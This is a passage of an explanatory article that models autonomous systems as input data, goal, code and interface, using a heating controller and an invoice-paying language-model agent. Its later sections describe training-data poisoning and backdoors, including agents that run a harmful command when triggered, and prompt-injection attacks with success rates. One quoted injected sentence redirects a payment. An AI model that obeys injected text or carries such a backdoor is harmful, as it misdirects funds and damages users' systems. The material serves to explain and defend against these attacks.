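# Autonomous systems as four parts: input data, a predefined goal, code and an interface to the world

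## What the four parts are and how they work together

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once started, chooses actions towards a goal without a person deciding each one. Examples include robot vacuum cleaners, programs that trade shares, and software that sorts and answers a company's e-mail. One way to define such a system is by its four parts: input data, a predefined goal, code that turns the data and the goal into decisions, and an interface through which the system acts on the physical or digital world.

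Engineers use all the elements of this working definition, though not always together. The Open University's free online course *An introduction to electronics* teaches a cycle in which sensors measure the surroundings, logic processes the measurements, and actuators (devices such as motors and switches) change something. *Analogue-digital systems and the modular decomposition of physical behaviour* (2018), a theoretical paper about software that controls physical equipment, gives the formula "physical system + interface for data exchange + algorithm". Neither lists the goal as a separate part. The dissertation *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) includes it, describing an autonomous agent as a software component that receives an objective and a description of the current situation and produces an output that influences the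 larger automation system.

Listing the goal separately is useful because it can vary while the other parts stay the same. Two thermostats of the same model, one set to 17 degrees and the other to 23, have the same sensor, program and switch, but they keep their rooms at different temperatures.

### The parts one by one

The examples here are a heating controller, which switches a heater on and off to keep a room at 20 degrees, and a software agent that pays a company's invoices. The two systems are very different, but the same four parts describe both.

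| Part | Heating controller | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | temperature readings | invoices, supplier and order records, replies from the bank, and the data that trained its language model |
| Goal | a target of 20 degrees | the instruction "Pay every valid invoice by its due date" |
| Code | one comparison | a language model and the ordinary software that runs it |
| Interface | thermometer and heater switch | mailbox, company databases and bank account |

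**Input data** is what the system receives while it runs, such as sensor readings, messages and files. For systems that learn, the term also covers the data that trained them. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the international standard for AI vocabulary, uses "input data" more narrowly, for data from which a system calculates an output, and defines training data separately. The wider sense is convenient because both kinds of data shape what the system does. The data only represents the world and can differ from it. For example, a room can be at 23 degrees while the number in the controller's memory is 20. *Analogue-digital systems* states as a principle that software has access only to its data, while the physical world is the one that matters, so designers should build the software to cope with any data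 that might arrive.

**The goal** is what the system is set to achieve. It can be a target value, a score to maximise or an instruction in words. "Predefined" means that somebody fixed it before the system began to act, though the system can still have intermediate aims. In *Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2018) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The rules of the game define winning, and at each position the robot chooses among strategies that each serve a sub-goal. He also separates requirements that the system must never violate from best-effort ones, such as saving energy, that it can trade against each other. *The Safety of Autonomy* points out that when a system has learned its task from examples, nobody defined the objective directly, so it has to be inferred from the data.

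**The code** turns the data and the goal into a choice of action. It may be a program that a person wrote line by line, or a learned model, which is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers (weights) that a training process adjusted using data. The heating controller's code is one comparison, short enough to check by eye. A learned model can have billions of weights, and reading them reveals very little about what the model will do with a given input.

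**The interface** consists of the channels through which the system observes and changes its surroundings. In a machine these are sensors and motors, and in a program they are accounts and software tools. A thermometer is part of the interface, while the number it delivers is input data. When a thermometer reads wrong, the code receives a wrong number, so it makes sense to count the error as a fault in the input data. The interface's border is partly a convention. Sifakis, for instance, places a thermostat's heating device in its environment, whereas in the four-part list the heater and its switch are an actuator and so part of the interface.

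The environment is everything outside the system that can affect it or be affected by its actions, so it is not one of the four parts. For the heating controller, the environment is a room and the weather. For the invoice agent, it includes suppliers, colleagues, the bank and anyone who can send an e-mail to the right address.

### Automatic and autonomous

Fire alarms and airbags have acted without human control for decades, but few people would call them autonomous. They fit the ISO/IEC definition of "automatic", which covers any process or system that functions without human intervention under specified conditions. Authors differ on what else a machine needs to count as autonomous.

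bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a German research institute for digital technology, adds that the task must be too complex for programmers to write down in advance what the system should do in every situation. The developers therefore cannot always predict the system's behaviour, which matters for safety. Sifakis reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He defines autonomy as the capacity to achieve a set of coordinated goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in the environment. He explains that a thermostat lacks this capacity because its designer worked out the whole decision process beforehand, for a fixed set of goals. The thermostat can also observe and control everything relevant in its limited environment, and its readings need no interpretation.

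Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, use three thermostats to show how gradual the shift from automatic to autonomous is. People tend to call a mechanical thermostat automatic, a programmable one automated, and one that learns the household's habits autonomous. They add that no clear boundaries separate these words and that different people will label the same machine differently. A rough test is whether a designer could have written out the right response to every possible input. A designer could do this in two lines for the heating controller, but nobody could do it for the invoice agent, since its input is whatever text people send.

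The four-part definition includes a heating controller, which has all four parts. Anyone who wants to reserve the word "autonomous" for remarkable machines will find this too broad. The definition requires the goal to be set in advance. bidt cites acatech, the German academy of engineering, which calls a system autonomous only if it can achieve "a predetermined goal" independently and without detailed programming. ISO/IEC holds one of several rival views, requiring an autonomous system to be able to change its own goal or domain of use.

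Scharre and Horowitz warn that autonomy belongs to particular tasks and seldom to a whole machine. A self-driving car steers itself, for example, but a passenger still picks the destination. They also warn against judging how dangerous a system is by how simple it is. A landmine is far more dangerous than a toaster, though both work by simple switches with no person involved once they are active.

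### Physical and digital systems

Practitioners use the word "autonomous" for pure software, such as programs that react to investment markets, as well as for the vehicles and robots it first brings to mind, according to *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (2021), which drew on academic literature and on interviews and group discussions with people in industry. The paper concluded that a definition should cover both forms. Other authors want a separate name for the physical kind. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses the term "physical AI" only for artificial systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback, and distinguishes them from conventional digital AI.

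Of the four parts, the interface is where physical and digital systems differ. A heater takes time to warm a room, wears out, and can stick. A payment program changes records in a database, often in less than a second. Digital systems can still have consequences outside the computer, since a payment can empty a company's account or cause a warehouse to ship goods. A physical system may also do most of its work on data before a motor turns.

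### The invoice agent

The invoice agent is a language-model agent. A language model is a learned model that continues text. Willison's *How coding agents work* gives the standard example of "the cat sat on the", for which the model will almost certainly suggest "mat". On its own, such a model only produces text. To make it act, developers wrap it in ordinary software, called a harness or scaffolding, that offers the model a set of tools. A tool is a function the software can run, such as one that searches a database or sends a message.

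Official and informal definitions now agree on this picture fairly well. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes agent systems in a request for public comment, NIST (2026), as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software that equips the model with tools "to take a range of discretionary actions". Another of its documents, NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, emphasises that the scaffolding lets the model act beyond simple text output. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, gets it into one line: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.)

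The harness sends the model the instruction, a list of the tools and a record of what has happened so far. If the text the model produces contains a request for a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends everything to the model again. Otherwise, the harness stops. ByteByteGo's *The Agent Loop*, an article in a software newsletter, contrasts this loop with a workflow, where developers fix the number and order of the steps before any input arrives. An invoice workflow, for example, would always read the invoice, check the order and then pay. In an agent, the model's output determines which steps occur and when to end.

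Suppose a small company connects a language model to the mailbox where invoices arrive, its list of approved suppliers, its order records and its bank account. The company also provides a tool for writing to a member of staff. It gives the agent the instruction "Pay every valid invoice by its due date", and nobody approves individual payments.

A furniture supplier sends an invoice for 1,200 euros. The model first outputs a request to open the attachment, and the harness returns the text. The next requests fetch the supplier's bank details and the matching order. The order is also for 1,200 euros and the account numbers are the same, so the model outputs a payment request. The harness passes it to the bank, and the bank returns a confirmation. The model then outputs a short closing message without a tool request, and the run ends.

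The model and the harness are both part of the code in this example. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) treats the generative model as policy, which proposes what to do, and the software around it as machinery, which checks, carries out, limits and records the proposals. The people who build a harness decide whether it checks anything, and the one in this example only passes requests along.

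### The loop in symbols

Both systems run through the same cycle. Let *t* number the steps and let *g* stand for the goal.

1. An observation oₜ arrives. It is the input data for step *t*.
2. The code takes the history of observations hₜ = (o₁, o₂, …, oₜ) together with the goal and returns an action: aₜ = f(hₜ, g).
3. The interface carries out aₜ.
4. The environment changes from its present state sₜ to a new one: sₜ₊₁ = E(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ). Here wₜ stands for everything else that happens in the meantime.
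5. The interface delivers a new observation oₜ₊₁ of that new state, and the cycle starts again.

Engineers call this a feedback loop, because the system's actions help determine the data it receives next. Nowaczyk notes that this also distinguishes an agent from a program that only predicts. For example, running a heater now changes the next temperature reading, but a weather forecast does not change tomorrow's weather.

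Some systems need the history in step 2 more than others. The heating controller needs only its latest reading. Without a history, the invoice agent might pay the furniture supplier twice, because the invoice is still in the mailbox after the first payment. Something therefore has to store the history, but the four-part list has no separate entry for memory.

The term wₜ accounts for causes other than the system, which are always present. Sifakis makes the same distinction when he divides the changes in an environment into controllable ones, which the agent triggers, and uncontrollable ones, which happen by themselves. He uses it to define a good plan. In a diagram of the environment, each state is a point and each possible change is an arrow, with one state marked "Bad" and another "Target". A plan is a set of points that excludes Bad, that no uncontrollable arrow leaves, and within which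 the agent's own actions can reach Target. A computer can find all such plans in advance for a small environment, but not for a street full of traffic, where there may be no guarantee that a plan exists. Real systems therefore look a limited number of steps ahead and recompute as they go.

### The heating controller in numbers

The heating controller is simple enough to work through completely. Let *T* be the room temperature in degrees, and let it be 5 degrees outside. At every step the room loses a tenth of the difference between inside and outside, and the heater, if it is on, adds 2.5 degrees:

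next temperature = T + 0.1 × (5 − T) + 2.5u

The heater variable *u* is 1 when the reading is below the target of 20 and 0 otherwise. In the loop's notation, the reading is oₜ, the target is *g*, the comparison is *f*, and the formula is *E*.

If the room starts at 18.5 degrees, the reading is below 20, so the heater comes on and the room warms to about 19.7, then to 20.7. The heater then stays off for a step and the room drops to 19.1. The temperature continues through 20.2, 18.7, 19.8 and 20.8 without settling on one value. At exactly 20 degrees, the heater stays off and the room loses 1.5 degrees in one step, falling to 18.5. Just below 20, the room loses about the same amount but the heater adds 2.5 degrees, so the temperature rises to just under 21. A working system therefore stays between 18.5 and 21 degrees.

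Each faulty case below has one broken part. In the first three, the heater runs whenever the room is below 23 degrees. A room at 23 degrees loses 1.8 degrees per step, so it falls to 21.2 with the heater off. With the heater on, it rises to 23.7.

| Condition | Part at fault | Room temperature | Recorded readings | Stored target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | none | 18.5 to 21 | 18.5 to 21 | 20 |
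| Sensor reads 3 degrees low | input data | 21.2 to 23.7 | 18.2 to 20.7 | 20 |
| Someone set the target to 23 | goal | 21.2 to 23.7 | 21.2 to 23.7 | 23 |
| Program adds 3 to the target | code | 21.2 to 23.7 | 21.2 to 23.7 | 20 |
| Heater stuck on | interface | climbs to 30 | climbs to 30 | 20 |

The sensor fault, the wrong target and the program error give the same range, and if the three systems start at the same temperature, they also produce the same temperature at every later step. Let *b* be the sensor's error, so that the reading is T + b when the room is at temperature T, and let *c* be whatever the program wrongly adds to the target g. The heater comes on when T + b < g + c, which is the same as T < g + c − b. The three values affect the room only through g + c − b, which is 23 in all three cases, so watching the room can't reveal them separately.

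### Finding the fault, and repairing it

So behaviour alone may not show which part failed. Even the stuck heater, which drives the room to 30 degrees, can't be identified from the final temperature, because a target mistyped as 200 would also keep the heater on for good. In both cases the room settles at 30 degrees because there it loses 2.5 degrees per step, as much as the heater adds.

Records from inside the system help a great deal in locating a fault. If the stored target is 23, the setting is wrong. If the stored target is 20 but the heater comes on at a reading of 22, the fault is probably in the program. If the program has sent the off command and the room keeps warming, the fault is probably in the heater or its switch. A sensor fault is harder to find because the recorded readings, which run from 18.2 to 20.7, look almost normal, so someone has to check them against a second thermometer.

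The invoice agent poses the same problem with higher stakes. Say the company's bank statement shows 1,200 euros going to an account that does not belong to the furniture supplier. The statement would look the same whether the cause was a forged invoice, a loosely worded instruction, an error by the model or a payment tool that mixed up two fields.

For similar reasons, Nowaczyk argues that developers should build agents from separate components with checks at the borders between them. A check that rejects a bad proposal also helps developers tell whether the defect lies in the planning, the environment or the interface. His example, an agent that diagnoses battery problems in a fleet of vehicles, is imagined, so this is an engineering argument without measured results. The heating arithmetic supports it, at least for simple systems, because every fault in the table can be identified once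 someone can inspect the parts separately.

It matters which part is at fault because a repair to the wrong part can appear to work. Suppose the sensor reads 3 degrees low and the occupants complain of the heat. The caretaker, who has no second thermometer, lowers the target to 17. The heater now comes on when the reading is below 17, which means the room is below 20. The room returns to between 18.5 and 21 degrees, and the complaints stop. The system now contains two errors that cancel each other, and it will work only as long as both remain.

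Then the sensor starts working again, or a technician replaces it during a routine service. The readings are correct again, but the target is still 17, so the room stays between 15.8 and 18.3 degrees. Anyone investigating the cold will probably start with the new sensor, because that is what changed, and find nothing wrong with it.

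## Failures and controls in the input data

Replacing a faulty thermometer ends the sensor fault at once, because the heating controller uses only data that arrives while it is running. The invoice agent also depends on the data it was trained on. *Core Elements of AI* (2020), a UK government guide, tells project teams to plan for both kinds of data.

Data that the system receives through its interface while running affects decisions for as long as it stays in the system's record. Training data is used earlier, when a training program feeds the model one example after another and adjusts the weights a little each time to bring the model's output closer to the example. The system no longer needs the examples after training, but their effect remains in the weights. Errors in training data are therefore harder to undo. An accountant can delete a false invoice, but to remove the effect of a false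 document in the training data, a developer has to repeat at least part of the training.

### Wrong, missing and stale readings

In *Analogue-digital systems and the modular decomposition of physical behaviour*, Beggs and Tucker use the name Autonomous Data Principle for the rule that software should cope with any data it may receive. Faulty sensors are the most obvious reason for this rule. Their framework also makes explicit an assumption that control software usually relies on, that every measurement lies within some margin ε of the true state. If calculations starting from such a measurement stay within a distance η of the truth until the next one arrives, they stay within η for the whole run, because they start again from each new measurement. A faulty sensor breaks the assumption, and the software can't detect this directly.

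The system can sometimes detect the fault indirectly. When a new measurement arrives, the calculated value should be within η of the truth and the measurement within ε of it, so the two should differ by less than η + ε. A larger gap means either the sensor or the model is wrong. This is one form of plausibility check, and it is stricter than a range check, which only rejects readings outside fixed limits.

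The heating controller can use the room formula for its predictions. Suppose its range check accepts readings from 0 to 40 degrees, and its plausibility check allows a gap of half a degree between prediction and reading. If a loose wire produces a reading of minus 50, the reading fails both checks. A thermometer stuck at 19.9 passes the range check. With that check alone, the heater would stay on because 19.9 is below the target, and the room would climb to 30 degrees. The plausibility check catches the fault after one step, because with the heater on the formula predicts 20.9, one degree above the reading.

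If no reading arrives, the program still has to do something. If it stores the missing value as 0, the heater stays on. If it reuses the last reading, the effect is the same as a thermometer stuck at that value. If it switches the heater off, the room cools towards 5 degrees, which may not matter in an empty office but would in a hospital ward. Beggs and Tucker treat the failure of a component as a separate mode of operation, with its own rules, which designers write before the failure happens.

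A reading can also be correct but too old. If every reading reaches the controller one step late, the heater stays on a step too long and then off a step too long. The room can climb to nearly 22 degrees and fall to about 17, whereas without the delay it stays between 18.5 and 21. A time stamp on each reading lets the program reject old ones, as long as the sensor and controller clocks agree.

The thermometer that reads 3 degrees low is harder to catch. A sudden jump of 3 degrees would fail the plausibility check, but thermometers also drift slowly. Once the error is there, let R be the reading, so that the room is really at R + 3. Putting this into the room formula gives

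next reading = R + 0.1 × (2 − R) + 2.5u

The controller's prediction has a 5 where this formula has a 2, so the gap is only 0.3 degrees and the check passes. The gap always has the same sign, so averaging it over many steps would show that something was wrong. It wouldn't show the cause, because a perfect thermometer would give the same readings if it were 2 degrees outside. Finding the cause requires a second measurement, of either the room or the weather.

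Two thermometers in the room reveal a disagreement without showing which one is wrong. With three, the program can take the middle value and ignore one bad sensor. If each fails independently with probability p, the chance that at least two are wrong at once is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. For p = 1%, that is about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,400. (On the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, one flight-control function acted on a single sensor.)

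The calculation assumes that the thermometers fail independently. Three thermometers above the same radiator will all show the same wrong temperature. If an event that makes all three wrong has even a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, it is more than three times as likely as two separate failures. A fourth thermometer in the same place would hardly help, but using sensors of different makes in different places helps more.

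### Correct numbers with the wrong meaning

Software can misinterpret a number that arrives on time from a working source if the sender and receiver use different units. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter this way. The spacecraft left Earth in December 1998 and disappeared on 23 September 1999 as it tried to enter orbit around Mars. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) reconstructs the events that led to the loss.

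The orbiter used flywheels to control which way it pointed, and it periodically fired small thrusters to slow the flywheels down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path. A program on the ground calculated the size of the push and wrote it to a file, which the navigators' software used to work out where the orbiter was going. The program wrote the values in pound-force seconds, although the file's specification required newton-seconds.

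One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons. When the thrusters gave a push of 4.45 newton-seconds, the file contained the number 1, which was correct in pound-force seconds. The navigation software treated it as 1 newton-second, so it underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45.

A rough calculation shows why such small pushes matter. The orbiter weighed 629 kilograms at launch, so a push of 4.45 newton-seconds would change its speed by 4.45 / 629, or about 7.1 millimetres per second. The software would have counted only 1.6 millimetres per second. Over 100 days, the missing 5.5 millimetres per second would add up to a position error of about 47 kilometres, ignoring the gravity of the Sun and planets. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, because sunlight pressed unevenly on the orbiter's lopsided solar panel.

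For the first four months of the flight, format errors made the file unusable, so the navigators relied on e-mails with the times of thruster firings. Engineers repaired the format, and the navigators used the file from April 1999, but its values were in the wrong units. Within about a week the navigators noticed that something was wrong, but their tracking method measured speed along the line between the orbiter and Earth, and most of the push from each firing was at right angles to that line.

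In the final week, the estimated altitude of the orbiter's closest approach to Mars fell from the planned 226 kilometres to between 150 and 170, and an hour before arrival it was 110. The orbiter could survive down to about 80 kilometres. Recalculating afterwards with the correct units gave 57 kilometres. The team had discussed a final emergency manoeuvre but had not prepared for one.

The orbiter's computer calculated the pushes correctly throughout, in metric units, and sent the results to Earth. The navigators did not learn this until long after launch, and the board thought that an early comparison with the tracking data might have exposed the mistake. A range check would probably not have caught it, because a push 4.45 times too small is still believable. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, the laboratory's director, Edward Stone, blamed an inability to recognise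 and correct "this simple error". The orbiter is an imperfect example of an autonomous system, because people on the ground planned its course corrections. But the same file would have done the same damage without them, and nobody would have become suspicious in April, as the navigators did.

Writing the unit next to every number is a simple precaution, though the label can be wrong too. The invoice agent has a similar problem with number formats. On a German invoice, "1.200" usually means one thousand two hundred, but software that follows the English convention reads it as one euro and twenty cents. *Core Elements of AI* recommends that teams understand their data "both structurally and semantically", meaning its layout and what it stands for.

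### Conditions unlike those in training

A learned model can also handle an input badly because few training examples resembled it, even if the input is accurate, current and in the right units. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use.

Suppose the invoice agent's model misreads 1% of typed invoices and 20% of photographed ones. The developers test it on a set of invoices that is 95% typed and 5% photographed. The average error is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 2%, and they approve it. Then the company takes on many small suppliers who photograph their invoices, and photographed invoices rise to half of the total. The average error is now 10.5%, even though the model hasn't changed and the test result was accurate for the invoices in the test.

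The meaning of the inputs can change, as well as their mix. A price that once signaled fraud becomes normal after two years of inflation. *Core Elements of AI* therefore asks whether data collected in one period will represent what the system encounters later.

The usual control is to restrict use to the conditions that the developers tested. The company might let the agent pay only typed invoices, in two languages, from existing suppliers, and have it send the rest to an employee. This works as long as the agent or another check can recognise borderline cases. Checking whether a supplier is on a list is easy, but checking whether an invoice is "similar to the training data" is much harder. The restriction also reduces the time the agent saves, because the unusual invoices are often the ones that take employees the longest.

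An attacker can search for inputs that make the system fail. With image-recognition models, changes too small for a person to notice can alter the result. The model adds up contributions from a very large number of pixels, so tiny changes that all push in the same direction can have a large total effect. A range check won't detect these changes because every pixel stays within its permitted range. A low average error rate doesn't rule out an attack either, since it is measured on inputs as they happen to arrive, and an attacker needs only one that fails. A second sensor of a different kind, such as radar beside a camera, makes the attack harder, because it succeeds only if the same altered picture fools both sensors or the code ignores their disagreement.

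### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also act earlier by planting material in the training data, which is called poisoning. The aim is often to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a certain trigger, such as an unusual phrase, appears in its input. Language models are exposed to poisoning because developers train them on enormous amounts of text from the public web, which anyone can add to.

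Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models safer because they need more data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) contradicts this. A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They gave each size about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per weight, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models.

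The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured how much more unpredictable the text became, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a noticeable breakdown. No attack succeeded with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the attack worked at every model size and the rise exceeded 200.

The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack still worked on the largest model, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller. If the attack had needed 0.1% of the data, a figure from earlier work, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would have taken about 155,000 such documents.

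The finding rests mainly on tests of gibberish output, a nuisance the researchers chose because they could measure it without further training. In smaller experiments, they got similar results for backdoors that made a model switch from English to German and, when they poisoned the later fine-tuning stage, comply with harmful requests. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. They did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start survives the training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, or whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents.

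Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned at most 0.1% of the initial training data and then turned the models into agents using only clean data. The backdoor survived, and when triggered, the agent issued a harmful command on the user's computer. The largest model, with 4 billion weights, was the most vulnerable. In 32 tries per prompt, it issued the command at least once for 10% to 93% of prompts, depending on the kind of trigger. Without the trigger, the models almost never issued the command and scored as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary ability tests, so a company testing such an agent on normal tasks would have found nothing wrong.

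Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in comments on public web pages would reach a real training set. They simulated this without posting anything on live sites. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. In 71.9% of those cases the comment survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the usual filters. Multiplying the three gives about 0.13% of all documents, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of one large training collection. The filters removed most of the planted text, but they also removed most pages with ordinary comments, because they select for quality and not for honesty.

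In the same study, later training weakened the models' preference for one company over its competitor. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and a model with 709 million weights kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models more vulnerable. The difference between the two behaviours may explain this, because ordinary later training gives a model many chances to change a general preference but hardly any to change its response to a trigger that never appears in the clean data. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same models, and all of these models are far smaller than the leading ones.

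*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the defences by when they act. Before training, developers can remove suspicious examples. During training, they can favour examples that seem reliable. Afterwards, they can look for signs of a backdoor or train the model further on a small clean set. Each defence has to find or outweigh something rare. If developers record which source each document came from and when, they can remove a source that turns out to be bad and retrain. Such a record doesn't show whether the content is true, however, and for text from the web it is often no more specific than "a comment by an unknown person".

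### Instructions hidden in the data

The invoice agent can also fail through prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in its input data for instructions. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026) describes a case on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Someone hid instructions in a public problem report, and an agent that read the report followed them and leaked data from private projects.

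Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A correctly written payment program stores a supplier's name in a field, and nothing typed into that field will run as a command. A language model has no such field and receives everything the harness sends as one long sequence, including the company's instruction and the text of the invoice. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give priority to the company's instruction, which helps a great deal. But the model processes all the parts with the same weights, and because it learned this priority from examples, the priority can fail on text unlike them.

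Deleting everything that looks like an instruction is no solution. A genuine invoice says "Please pay within 30 days to the account below", and the agent is there to act on that. Whether a sentence is a harmless request or an attempt to take over depends on its meaning and on who wrote it. (The overlap also makes it harder to say where the input data ends and the goal begins.)

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and traces every attack on agents' use of tools to misplaced trust. It also describes attacks that persist in an agent's long-term memory. Text from one web search can enter that memory and influence an unrelated task weeks later, so deleting the original document is not enough to stop the attack.

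Developers now measure how often such attacks succeed. The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes one test by the security firm Gray Swan that used 1,130 different attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, tools and graphical interfaces. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results for competing models. OpenAI's figures for its own models come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) and, for the newer GPT-6 Sol, from Cross's trade-news article *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

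| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1 attempt | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1 attempt | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's test of instructions hidden in content | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of instructions hidden in content | 2.87% |
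| Claude Opus 5 | web browser, no added safeguards | 3.70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | web browser, added safeguards | none in 129 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | restricted coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | graphical interface, 1 attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 78.6% |

Conditions affect resistance to prompt injection at least as much as the model does. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting, but most attacks succeeded in another. The ranking of models can even reverse between tests. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded less often against Sol than against its sister models Terra (30.4% within 15 attempts) and Luna (43.9%), but Sol did worst of the three in OpenAI's test. So a buyer can learn little from a single percentage for "resistance to prompt injection" unless the test resembles the buyer's own use.

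The number of attempts matters because an attacker can easily send another e-mail. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For Sol, with p = 3.1% and k = 15, this gives 38%, but the measured figure was 20%, so the attempts were evidently not independent. Probably some scenarios were easy to break and others resisted every attempt. If so, a company's risk depends mainly on which kind it has built.

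The browser test used two added safeguards, one to detect injected instructions in what the model reads and one to review risky actions before they happen. Anthropic had earlier found a similar benefit for Claude Opus 4.5, where improved safeguards cut the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4% against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, which is a good result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample, it would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers will also study the safeguards once they know about them.

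Training agents on more known attacks does not reliably protect them from prompt injection. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, since a large collection may contain the same attack many times. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI has acknowledged that the problem may never be fully solved. Schneier thinks that preventing it in general is impossible, though blocking it in specific cases is getting much better. On either view, a company whose agent is connected to a bank account should assume that an injected instruction will occasionally get through and design the rest of the system accordingly.

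### A false invoice in the correct format

A criminal can deceive the invoice agent without a hidden instruction. Suppose an e-mail arrives with an invoice for 1,200 euros that appears to come from the furniture supplier. It has the supplier's logo, a valid date and the right order number, but the bank account belongs to somebody else.

A format check confirms that every field is present, the date exists, the amount is a number, and the account number has the right length and check digits. The false invoice passes this check, including the check digits, which catch typing errors, because the criminal typed his own account number correctly. It also passes a plausibility check on the amount, because the company expected to pay 1,200 euros. The false account number, like the pushes in the Mars orbiter's file, looks just like a true one.

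Comparing the invoice with data from another source can catch the fraud. The company's supplier list contains a different account number, so the payment should stop. This works only while the list is independent of the mailbox. If the agent may update the list whenever an e-mail announces new bank details, the criminal can send that e-mail first, and the invoice will then match the list. If each entry records its origin, such as "confirmed by telephone in March" or "taken from an e-mail yesterday", the company can refuse to pay based on details that came from an e-mail. If the real supplier sends an otherwise correct invoice for chairs that it never delivered, every document still matches, and the company can detect the problem only by having someone check the warehouse.

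The same comparison can protect against injected instructions if the model that reads the invoice no longer chooses the next tool. At present it does both, so text in the invoice can influence the choice. The company could instead use a model without tools only to copy the order number and the amount from the invoice. Ordinary software would then look up the order, take the account number from the supplier list and pay if the amounts agree. A hidden sentence such as "send the money to this account instead" might still make the model produce a wrong order number or amount, but it could do nothing worse, and the software would check both. Limits on what the payment tool will accept can reduce the remaining damage.

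A fixed procedure makes the system less flexible. When a supplier writes that half the chairs arrived broken and proposes to take 400 euros off, the sensible response depends on the letter's contents, and the procedure has no step for handling them. The company can send such letters to an employee, or it can let the model decide and accept that whoever writes the letter has some influence over the payment.

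## Failures and controls in the goal

The supplier's letter about the broken chairs also shows a gap in the invoice agent's goal, even though all the data is correct. "Pay every valid invoice by its due date" does not mention damaged goods, so an agent could follow it exactly by paying the full 1,200 euros. Most employees would realise that the company would rather pay 800.

### Four forms of goal

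| Form | Who sets it | When | What it leaves unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target value, such as 20 degrees | user or installer | before or during operation | how much energy the heater may use, and whether anyone is at home |
| Reward function | developer | before training | every effect that does not change the score |
| Instruction in words | user | at the start of a task | what "valid" means, and whom to pay first if money runs short |
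| Standing rule document | developer | before release, for all tasks | how the rules apply to cases that the writers did not foresee |

A target value is the easiest form of goal to check, because anyone can compare it with a reading. It also contains the least information, so the heating controller would keep an empty house at 20 degrees all winter.

A reward function is a formula or program that scores what a system does. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, where the system tries many actions and the training program adjusts the system's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers normally don't use the function after training, so correcting an error in it means training the system again.

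Instructions in words can express much more, but they depend on how the reader understands them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) contrasts asking for "a concise summary" with asking for a three-sentence summary. Anyone can check the three-sentence version by counting, but three long, useless sentences would pass.

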